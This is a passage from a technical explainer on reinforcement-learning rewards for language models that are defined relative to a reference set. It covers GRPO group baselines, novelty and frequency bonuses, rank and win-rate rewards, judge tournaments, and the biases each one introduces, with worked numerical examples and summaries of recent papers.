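# Reward signals defined relative to a reference set of other outputs

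## What it means to score an output against other outputs

In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Often the reward depends only on the output being scored, as when a checker marks an answer right or wrong, or a simulated robot gets a point for every metre it walks. Other rewards depend on how the output compares with other outputs. For example, a joke may score higher if it is unlike the others in its batch, an answer if it has seldom come up before, or a robot's path if it ends where no earlier path ended. The outputs used for comparison form the *reference set*, and the choice of that set strongly affects what the program learns.

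### One training update

A language model in training is a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs given a prompt. Write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. One complete output sampled from the policy during training is a *rollout*. Once the rollout has a reward, the parameters move by

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

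The gradient on the right is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. The *advantage*, $A(y)$, determines the size of the step and whether it follows or reverses that direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. An advantage near zero leaves the policy almost unchanged.

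The raw reward could serve as $A(y)$, but the updates would be noisy. If all rewards lie between 7 and 9, every sampled output is pushed up, even the poor ones, and it takes many samples to separate good outputs from poor ones. Trainers therefore subtract a *baseline*, a number close to the expected reward, and use the difference as the advantage. This doesn't change the expected update, because probabilities sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] = 0$ for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on $y$.

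A common way to get a baseline for a language model is to sample several rollouts for the same prompt. These $K$ rollouts are a *group*, and the others in it are a rollout's *groupmates*. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward and often divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

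Suppose one of four rollouts solves a problem, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the differences from it are 0.75 for the solution and −0.25 for each failure. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four rollouts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

### Absolute and relative rewards

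For a given prompt, an absolute reward is a function $r(y)$ of the output alone. A relative reward is a function $r(y; S)$ of the output and a reference set $S$, so the same output can receive a different reward when the set changes.

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a city. In a group of four rollouts, one answers "Lisbon" and three answer "Paris". Earlier in training, "Lisbon" came up 100 times and "Paris" 400 times. Before training began, someone stored three answers from the untrained model: "Paris", "Rome" and "London".

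Published work supplies a scoring rule for each of these sets. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) uses two of them to train models on mathematics. One is a penalty equal to the number of other outputs in the group with the same answer, divided by the group size. The other is a bonus of $\min\{1, \sqrt{1/N}\}$, where $N$ is the number of times the answer has appeared for that question. For the stored answers, *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty as the distance to the nearest response in a fixed sample from a base model. With distance set to 0 for the same city and 1 for a different one, the scores are as follows.

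| Reference set | Rule | "Lisbon" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupmates | minus the repeats, divided by group size | 0 (the maximum) | −0.5 |
| History of training | $\sqrt{1/N}$ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Stored answers | distance to the nearest | 1 | 0 |

The answer "Lisbon" is novel relative to the batch and the stored answers, but not relative to the history. It stays novel relative to the stored answers however many times the model gives it. All of these scores are correct, because "novel" means little until the comparison is specified. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) ask "novel to whom?" and borrow an answer from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in all of human history. They study the first kind in language models, since a record of a model's earlier behaviour is enough to test for it.

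### What goes into the reference set

The most convenient reference set is the group itself, since the trainer has already sampled it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the group this way in a reward called DARLING. A trained classifier sorts the responses to a prompt into clusters with the same meaning. Each response's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other responses in the group that fall outside its cluster. In the paper's illustration, two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the three other jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all three others, so their diversity is 3/3.

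Other methods also compare an output with earlier ones. Novelty search, an evolutionary method that selects for unusual behaviour, usually compares each individual with the current population and an archive of earlier individuals (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021, *BR-NS*). For language models, *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a memory for each prompt that holds numerical summaries of past responses alongside those of the other responses in the group. *The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores features of past rollouts and clusters them to find recurring errors, so that the reward can discourage them.

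Chen and colleagues point out that a model's responses can differ from one another while all staying close to what the base model would have written. A frozen reference set can detect this failure, but a group-based reward can't, because it only compares the responses with one another. A frozen model can also serve as the reference, in which case the reference set is in effect everything that model would be likely to write. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving a bonus to correct rollouts that have low probability under a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning.

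The reference set can also consist of outside texts, though the examples here are measures of creativity, not training rewards. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring short Persian literary texts, multiplies a text's rarity in the language at large by its rarity among texts on the same topic. A popular measure for English counts word sequences that do not occur in a model's training data. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked this measure against 8,618 annotations by expert writers. The writers judged only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter for this kind of novelty to be creative. Distance from a reference set shows only that an output is different, which is why many of these rewards are multiplied by a quality score or given only to correct answers.

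### How to make the comparison

*Distance* suits open-ended text, where no two outputs match exactly. The score depends on whether the rule averages the distances or takes the smallest. The two "bug" jokes score 2/3 on average distance, because each is far from the two unrelated jokes. They score zero on distance to the nearest neighbour, because the distance between them is zero. Hu and colleagues use the nearest neighbour, and Li and colleagues use the average.

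*Frequency* can be used only when outputs fall into countable classes, as final answers to mathematics problems do. Song and colleagues found that even with a large sampling budget, their base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, which is few enough to count how often each one occurs.

A *rank* reward keeps only the order of the outputs' quality scores. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) sorts 25 outputs for the same prompt and assigns each the value $(\text{rank}+1)/26$, counting ranks from zero, so the best gets 25/26 no matter how far its score is above the others. The comparison set can also be fixed. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward is the share of a fixed reference policy's outputs that score no higher than the output being evaluated.

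An output's *marginal contribution* is the score of the whole set minus the score of the set without that output. Suppose the score is the number of different cities in the set. The four city answers, three "Paris" and one "Lisbon", then score 2. Removing "Lisbon" lowers the score to 1, so "Lisbon" contributes 1. Removing any one "Paris" leaves the score at 2, so each "Paris" contributes 0.

### Whether the set changes

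A reference set that grows or turns over makes the reward *nonstationary*, meaning that the same output receives different rewards at different times. This is arguably what a novelty reward should do, since, as Albalak and colleagues observe, an original artifact stops being novel as soon as it exists. But it also means that the policy's training target keeps changing. Maniparambil and colleagues used a frozen reference to prevent this drift during training.

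A reference set can also be a window of recent outputs, a middle option between frozen and ever-growing sets. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a trial in which a model proposed research ideas and lost reward for sharing words with ideas from the previous pass through the data. Its ideas stayed varied, but they were not markedly more effective than those from the main run without the penalty. The length of the window can determine how often the comparison has any effect. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training agents that act over many turns, penalises decisions resembling recurrent past failures. The penalty applied in 88 of 400 updates with a history window of 25, but in only 3 with unlimited history. By the last update, a single cluster held 1,200 of the 1,368 stored failures, which probably obscured the smaller and more recent patterns.

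### A relative baseline is not a relative reward

GRPO compares rollouts with one another whatever the reward is, and this invites a confusion. Go back to the problem with a checkable solution. A right answer earns 1 among three failures and 1 among three successes, so the reward is absolute. Before any division by the standard deviation, its advantage is 0.75 in a group with three failures and 0.25 in a group with one. But the group enters only through the baseline. What one rollout contains has no effect on whether its groupmates are right, so on average the update still pushes up the share of right answers. (The group mean does include the rollout's own reward. Averaging the groupmates alone removes that dependence, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the two versions differ only by a constant factor of $K/(K-1)$, provided nobody divides by the standard deviation.)

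With the penalty for repeats, each of the three "Paris" answers gets −0.5. If a fourth "Paris" replaced "Lisbon", each of the original three would fall to −0.75, so having "Lisbon" there instead raises each of their rewards by 0.25. This effect of one output on the rewards of the others is its *externality*, and it is absent under an absolute reward. Here, the mean reward of the other outputs depends on the output for which it serves as a baseline, so the usual argument that subtracting a baseline doesn't change what training optimises no longer applies. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting this mean does change it.

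One can test whether an output's reward depends on the rest of its group by replacing another output in the group and checking whether the reward changes, before subtracting any baseline. Some relative rewards stay the same. With a frozen reference set, $r(y; S)$ is a fixed function of $y$ for the whole run, and the usual argument for baselines holds. A reward based on a count of past answers can change from step to step, but if the trainer takes the count before the current group arrives, outputs in the same step don't affect each other's rewards.

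The choice of baseline still matters when there are few samples. Scored against the history of training, "Lisbon" has a bonus of 0.1 in two versions of Song and colleagues' method. One version subtracts the mean bonus of the other answers in the group, here 0.05, which leaves +0.05. "Lisbon" is encouraged even though it is a familiar answer, because "Paris" is more familiar. Song and colleagues introduced another version, which subtracts a constant instead, to prevent this. With the constant at 0.5, "Lisbon" gets −0.4, and only answers that have appeared fewer than four times get a positive signal.

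### Why people use relative rewards

One reason to reward outputs for differing from others is that search can stall. Salehi and colleagues placed a simulated robot in a maze where the direct route to the goal leads into dead ends. Scoring robots by their distance to the goal trapped them there, while novelty search, which ignored the goal, found robots that reached it. Language-model training can stall when a model solves an easy prompt every time, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Hu and colleagues add a bonus for correct solutions unlike those already in memory. On six mathematics benchmarks, that bonus alone raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, by 4.2 points over plain GRPO.

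Recent work is more often motivated by loss of diversity. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for quality alone, its average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08 on NoveltyBench, which tests variety in open-ended responses. Training with DARLING gave an average of 5.49 and higher measured quality. Song and colleagues found that as a model settles on answers to questions it has solved, it also tries fewer different answers to questions it hasn't solved, where variety would help most.

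Sometimes there is no trustworthy absolute scale. *Compute Aligned Training* notes that a reward model score of 5.0 may be excellent on a hard prompt but mediocre on an easy one. Ranking an output against past scores pooled from many prompts would mix the two cases, so the paper ranks each output only against others that answer the same prompt.

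## Comparison with the group average, by rank and by win rate

GRPO with an absolute reward is the mildest form of comparison, but the make-up of the group still affects how much each answer counts. Suppose a checker marks eight answers to one problem as right or wrong. If a share $\hat p$ of them is right, *SPPO* (2026), a paper on training for long reasoning tasks, gives the GRPO advantages as

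$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | If right, no division | If wrong, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

In a group of eight, a lone right answer has seven times the advantage of one of seven right answers. Subtracting the group mean is enough to produce that ratio, as the undivided columns show. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. With the division, the positive advantages add up to 2.65 for one right answer in eight and to 4 for an even split. Without it, they add up to 0.875 and 2, so the division gives lopsided groups more weight relative to balanced ones. In a large group, the expected update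 for a prompt with success rate $p$ is $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than $p$. A small gain in success rate therefore raises this objective about five times as much on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time as on one that it solves half the time.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also erases the size of the differences between rewards. With two rollouts, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 become +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.51 and 0.49. Gao and colleagues note that only the sign of the difference remains at $K=2$, and they left the division out of all their own estimators. Larger groups have a similar problem when every rollout fails but some earn a small shaping reward, which is extra credit for something other than success. If four failed rollouts earn shaping rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of 1.73, the same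 as a single correct solution would get in a group of four.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in agents that act over many steps. Once the shaping reward dominates the spread within a failed group, its weight cancels out of the advantage, so reducing the weight doesn't help. The study's training code worsened the effect by pooling up to 200 individual steps instead of four whole runs. The largest possible advantage in a pool of $n$ rewards is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 1.73 for four runs and 14 for 200 steps. The measured advantages reached 5 to 9.

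The model learns nothing from a group of outputs that are all right or all wrong, and such groups are common. With eight rollouts per group, a model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight right in 43% of groups. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found that the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training, so most of the sampling had almost no effect on the model.

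### The bias from discarding uniform groups

Some trainers discard groups whose outputs all receive the same reward, and others keep them with an advantage of zero. Either way, the groups that change the model are a selected sample. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, worked out how this selection affects the baseline.

Take a hard problem with a success rate of $p = 0.1$ and groups of four. All four answers fail in 65.6% of groups, and all four succeed in 0.01%. Both kinds drop out, which leaves 34.4% of the groups. Every remaining group has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.25. The average over the remaining groups is

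$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{kept}] = \frac{p - p^K}{1-(1-p)^K-p^K} = \frac{0.0999}{0.3438} \approx 0.29,$$

almost three times the true success rate. With groups of eight the figure is 0.18. Yang and colleagues prove that the kept groups overstate the success rate whenever $p<1/2$ and understate it whenever $p>1/2$, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For $p < 1/K$ the baseline is too high in every single kept group.

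They conclude that training gives too little credit to right answers on hard prompts. In the example, a right answer in a kept group gets an average advantage of 0.68, compared with $1-p = 0.9$. But almost all of that shortfall comes from including the answer's own reward in the group mean. At $K=4$, this shrinks the expected advantage to three quarters of its proper size on every prompt, hard or easy, which here gives 0.675. The selection mainly affects wrong answers, which get −0.28 on average in a kept group, where the true success rate would give them −0.1.

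The bias also affects training less than it might seem to. A discarded group would have contributed an update of exactly zero, so the expected update from a kept group is the expected update from any group divided by the probability of keeping it. The update therefore has the same direction but is larger, by a factor of 2.9 in the example. The difference in size matters only if the trainer replaces discarded groups with fresh ones, because prompts with extreme success rates then gain weight per kept group. Yang and colleagues state that the baseline is unbiased over all sampled groups. Their remedy tracks the model's success rate across batches and gives harder prompts more weight, and it improved GRPO and its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. This is decent evidence for giving hard prompts more weight, whether or not the original weighting is called a bias.

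### Rare right answers that the group never contains

A group can have mixed results and still miss something important. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 2% of its answers use a rare but correct method. If the group contains both right and wrong answers but none that use the rare method, the update strengthens the common methods at the rare one's expense. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability of this event. With success rate $\mu$ and a rare correct share $\tau$, it is

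$$(1-\tau)^K - (\mu-\tau)^K - (1-\mu)^K.$$

The first term is the chance of missing the rare method, and the other two remove the groups that are uniformly right or wrong. In the example, the probability that a group misses the rare method but still has both right and wrong answers is 0.48 for groups of two, 0.84 for groups of eight and 0.52 for groups of 32. The middle sizes, which most trainers use, are the worst, because very small groups are often uniform, which makes them harmless, and large groups usually contain the rare method.

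Plyusov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family with group sizes from 2 to 32. Average single-attempt accuracy on mathematics problems rose with group size, from 36.2% at two to 37.3% at eight and 39.2% at 32. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell from 75.0% at two to 64.1% at eight, then rose to 70.1% at 32. The untrained model's pass@256 was 70.5%, so after training with groups of eight, the model no longer solved some problems that it could previously solve in 256 tries.

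The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma = 0.5$. Training directly for pass@k produces a factor of the same form. A group with seven right answers out of eight keeps 35% of its weight, while a group with one right answer keeps 94%. At group size eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6%. Pass@256 also rose in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms.

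It is less certain how much of this comes from protecting rare answers. The weighting also makes the average update smaller, and when Plyusov and colleagues lowered the learning rate by a matching amount instead, pass@256 reached 69.2%, most of the way to the 70.3% reached with the weighting. On tasks outside mathematics, the lower learning rate closed much less of the gap, reaching 57.9% compared with 63.3% for the weighting. They also found that pass@k fell during training on mazes with only one correct path each, where there is no second method to lose. Some of the decline must therefore happen between prompts, as the model stops solving some problems altogether.

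### A baseline from the history of a preference group

The baseline can also come from past rewards. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters with similar tastes and keep a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of the rewards for each cluster. Their method, P-GRPO, measures each new reward against that history. If $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current group of rollouts, the new advantage is

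$$\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p} = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

The second term is the same for the whole group and measures how well the group did relative to the cluster's past rewards. If those rewards average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and every rollout in a new group scores 0.5, GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero, while P-GRPO gives each one +1.

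Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO favours the tastes of the majority, but the argument is weaker than it sounds because all the rollouts in a GRPO group answer the same prompt for the same user. A historical mean that the trainer fixes before sampling is an ordinary baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected update. The lasting difference is that P-GRPO divides by the spread of rewards across a cluster's history instead of the spread within one small group. The measured gain was modest. In a test of picking a user's next film from four candidates, P-GRPO was right 65.77% of the time and GRPO 63.79%.

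### From scores to ranks

All of these methods assume that the size of a reward is meaningful. When rewards come from a learned model rather than a checker, a few extreme scores can obscure the differences among the rest. For example, if four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 90, the average is 24, and the first three fall below it by nearly the same amount.

| Score | Mean and standard deviation | Ranks, then mean and standard deviation |
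|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| 3 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −1.34 |

When the scores are used directly, the second-best of the four answers gets nearly the same penalty as the worst. Ranking spaces the four evenly, so the second-best answer becomes more likely instead of less. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) measured how much contrast between clean answers remains when other rewards in a group of 16 are corrupted. When the corrupted rewards were off by four standard deviations, ordinary scaling kept 14.5% of the contrast, while a scaling rule that limits the influence of extreme rewards kept 52.9%.

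The idea is older than language models. Evolution strategies improve a set of parameters by trying many random variations and moving towards the ones that do well. In a technique called fitness shaping, researchers replace the raw scores, known as fitness, with fixed values that depend only on rank. These values need not be evenly spaced. A common scheme from natural evolution strategies gives a population of four the weights 0.48, 0.02, −0.25 and −0.25, so nearly all the positive weight goes to the top-ranked variation. With any such scheme, squaring all the scores or taking their logarithms leaves the update unchanged, provided the scores are positive, because neither operation changes their order.

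A reward based on rank ignores the size of a lead, so it can favour a strategy with a much lower average score. Suppose one strategy always scores 5, and another scores 100 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second averages 40 but loses to the first 60% of the time, so ranking favours the first. That may be what a trainer wants if the 100s are errors of the reward model, but it is a serious loss if they are real. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains a model to tell jokes, first kept ordinary scaling because the gaps between the jokes' ratings recorded how strongly the judges preferred one to another. The ratings were heavily skewed, with a median advantage of −0.479, and ranking moved the median to zero.

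Several groups have used ranks to train language models. *GOPO* (2026) replaces GRPO's scaled rewards with values based on rank. Its model reached about the same quality as GRPO's, but sooner. By step 175 it had the validation reward that GRPO reached only at the end of its run, and it won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO model.

Niu and colleagues use ranks to recover a signal from groups in which every answer is right. Where a checker exists, they add a bonus to its score $s_i$:

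$$s_i + \tau\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i}-1\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's rank, 1 is best, and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. In a group of eight, the best answer gets $1.00\,\tau$, the second $0.995\,\tau$, the fourth $0.76\,\tau$ and the last nothing. The formula separates the lower ranks well and the top two hardly at all. If the trainer then divides by the standard deviation, $\tau$ cancels out in an all-right group, just as the weight of a shaping reward does in an all-wrong one. Low-ranked right answers would get large negative advantages, so Niu and colleagues set a floor on how negative the advantage of a right answer can be, and a matching ceiling for wrong ones.

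Their ranking puts right answers ahead of wrong ones and then favours shorter answers. A learned ranking model decides only among right answers of similar length. They report higher accuracy, and also the lowest token use of the methods they compared, as expected when the rank rewards shorter answers. For tasks without a checker they use $(r_{\max}-r_i)/(r_{\max}-1)$ alone, which runs evenly from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. On mathematics and logic this did slightly worse than the version with the checker.

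### Win rates and tournaments

There is usually no checker for a travel plan or a research report, so trainers ask another language model to judge. A judge that scores each output separately tends to give them all similar scores. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show a group of outputs whose scores fell in a narrow band. When they had the judge score the same outputs repeatedly, the scores for a single output varied about as much as those for different outputs. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales this noise up to the size of a full training signal.

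The judge can instead compare two outputs at a time. An output's win rate is the share of its groupmates that it beats:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,].$$

If the judge is consistent and there are no ties, the win-rate reward equals the evenly spaced rank reward of Niu and colleagues. Comparing every pair in a group of $K$ outputs takes $K(K-1)/2$ judgments, or 28 for a group of eight, which is why much of the work on win rates is about reducing that number. Zhang and colleagues tried five comparison formats on a travel-planning benchmark and measured how often each trained model's plans beat a fixed set of reference plans.

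| Format | Comparisons for 8 outputs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each output with one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The anchor is the output that the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Comparing every other output only with the anchor takes few comparisons but gives little information about how those outputs compare with one another. In a knockout with a random draw, two strong outputs can meet in the first round, eliminating one of them early. The seeded format uses seven comparisons with the anchor to set a rough order, then runs a knockout of seven more, pairing the top seed with the bottom one and so on. It comes within half a point of comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons. Each comparison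 takes two judge calls because Zhang and colleagues show the judge the outputs in both orders to cancel its bias towards one position.

In the main experiments, ArenaRL won 41.8% of comparisons on travel planning against 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores, and 64.3% against 25.2% on research reports. Those gaps probably overstate the benefit of comparing outputs. The pairwise judge received the model's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer, while the judge for the GRPO runs scored only the final answer. On research reports, GRPO produced a valid answer for only 17% of the prompts, and its win rate covers only those. The gap on writing benchmarks, where every system is scored on the same tasks, is smaller, at 6.7 points, and easier to trust.

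*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the same knockout several times, with a new random draw each time. An output earns a point for each round it wins, and the trainer rescales the totals so that the best output in the group gets 1 and the worst 0. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight rollouts per prompt.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours | Score after first epoch |
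|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |

One knockout makes fewer judge calls than separate scoring but takes five times as long, probably because each call contains two long reports and later rounds can't start until earlier ones finish.

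The results support tournaments in general better than they support any particular format. Adding a fourth knockout lowered the score by six points, but after a second epoch the score with three knockouts fell to 47.8 and the score with four rose to 55.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, and these differences between neighbouring settings are as large as the gaps between methods. The best tournament after two epochs, in which the judge picked two winners from each set of four, scored 55.1. The best alternative, which scores each output separately, reached 50.7. The same language model was the judge in both training and these evaluations, so some of the gain may come from fitting that model's particular preferences, though the team reports that the method also worked with other judges.

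In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) have the judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, compare outputs on one criterion at a time. Training starts with a single criterion, such as plot structure, and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. They chose the 100-step interval after training models on single criteria. In those runs, performance on the trained criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. A model can evidently over-optimise a narrow criterion long before it stops improving on it.

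Three professional annotators preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. On a fiction benchmark, the model trained with the full method beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons. The win rate was 69.6% without the gradual introduction of criteria, and only 55.7% when criteria were introduced gradually but outputs were scored separately instead of compared with each other. On health questions, comparing outputs added little, with an improvement of 14.6% for the full method and 13.4% with separate scores. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria are easier to check, for instance whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, so a judge can score them reliably without a second answer to compare. The method also requires many judgments, up to 364 per prompt with eight rollouts and 13 criteria.

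### Why the average win rate cannot show progress

The average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the outputs are. Comparing every pair of $K$ outputs produces $K(K-1)/2$ wins, and dividing by $K-1$ to get win rates and by $K$ to average them gives one half. (Ties worth half a win to each side don't change this.) The average reward is therefore the same for a group of brilliant stories as for a group of terrible ones, and it stays the same throughout training. Because the mean is constant, subtracting it doesn't shrink the update by a factor of $(K-1)/K$, as it does with absolute rewards. In Tournament-GRPO the average differs from one half but is just as uninformative, because a single knockout among eight outputs always gives an average reward of 0.29. Tournament-GRPO therefore relied on a separate benchmark to follow progress.

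A flat reward curve is compatible with improvement. Motwani and colleagues prove this for an idealised update of small size $\beta$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true quality between two outputs for the same prompt, and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better one. The average quality then changes by about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big].$$

Quality rises while outputs differ and the judge can identify the better one. It stops rising when the outputs become equally good or the judge starts choosing at random, and it falls when the judge ranks the worse output higher. The average win rate is one half in all these cases.

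A win rate shows progress when the opponents stay fixed. Motwani and colleagues tested their model against the original one throughout training, and its win rate rose to about 75% by step 1,300. A fixed set of opponents can also define the reward. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, the reward is an answer's quantile among a frozen model's answers. The frozen model's own answers average about one half, and a model that improves on them scores higher. Using quantiles also simplifies the mathematics. Training of this kind usually balances the reward against a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the frozen model. The ideal policy then includes a normalising constant that trainers normally can't compute. The frozen model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the constant is $\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ for every prompt.

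A model can outgrow a fixed set. Once an answer beats all the stored ones, its reward is 1, and a still better answer gets no more. The experiments in that paper show a related effect. When the training answers came from the frozen model itself, collecting more answers to compare them with steadily improved the result. When they came from a stronger model, most already lay at or beyond the top of the range, and one to three stored answers did almost as well as 20. With one stored answer, the reward depends only on whether the new answer matches or beats it. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 50.6% of comparisons on a standard chat benchmark after correction for length, against 47.7% for DPO, a widely used method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

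### Cycles, weak competitors and duplicates

Ranking requires that outputs can be put in a consistent order. A judge may prefer story A to B for its plot, B to C for its style, and C to A for its characters. In a group with one of each, every win rate is one half and the model learns nothing. If the group has a second copy of B, and ties count as half a win, A's win rate rises to 0.67 and C's falls to 0.33, so training makes A more common. Once there are two copies of A and one each of B and C, C has the highest win rate, at 0.67. This cycle can continue indefinitely without the stories improving by the judge's standards, and the average win rate stays at one half throughout.

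A knockout tournament hides a cycle because it always produces a winner. Suppose story A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a fourth story, D, loses to all three. If A first plays B, C wins the tournament. If A first plays C, B wins, and if A first plays D, A wins. The draw alone decides which story the training encourages. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each pair on several dimensions and normalises each dimension separately, which keeps plot and style apart until the end. Within each dimension, though, it averages an output's results against the other outputs in its group, and in a complete cycle that average is zero.

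Even with a consistent judge, an answer's win rate depends on the other answers in the group. In a group of one good answer and one mediocre one, the win rates are 1 and 0. If the group also contains six failures, the good answer's win rate is still 1, but the mediocre answer's rises to 0.86. The order is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.14, and the mediocre answer moves from well below average to well above it. An absolute reward would also put the mediocre answer above the new mean, but the gap between the two rewards would not change. Win rates therefore separate good answers from excellent ones most clearly when the group contains few failures.

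Copies of the best answer lower its reward, even when variety isn't a goal. Alone among three worse answers, it has a win rate of 1, but if three of the four outputs are copies of it, each has 0.67. If the format doesn't allow ties, identical answers also get different rewards. Three identical answers and one worse one would take ranks one to four, with rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. After subtracting the mean of 0.5, one of the three identical answers has a negative advantage purely by chance, and the update makes it less likely. The judge in Tournament-GRPO must always name a fixed number of winners, so it has to separate identical answers in this way. Repeating the tournament with new draws averages out some of this randomness but requires more judge calls.

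## Rewards for differing from the rest of the batch

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow what a model produces. Each update makes the good answers in a group more likely, so the next group contains more of the same answers. Under an absolute reward, a model can stop producing a second good answer that works differently without losing any reward. Researchers introduced rewards for differing from the rest of the group to encourage models to keep producing such answers.

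*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measures the narrowing in correct solutions to six sets of mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. After GRPO, a Qwen-2.5 model repeated more equations and wording on all six sets, and the embeddings of its solutions were closer together. (An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.) On grade-school problems, the share of distinct equations fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

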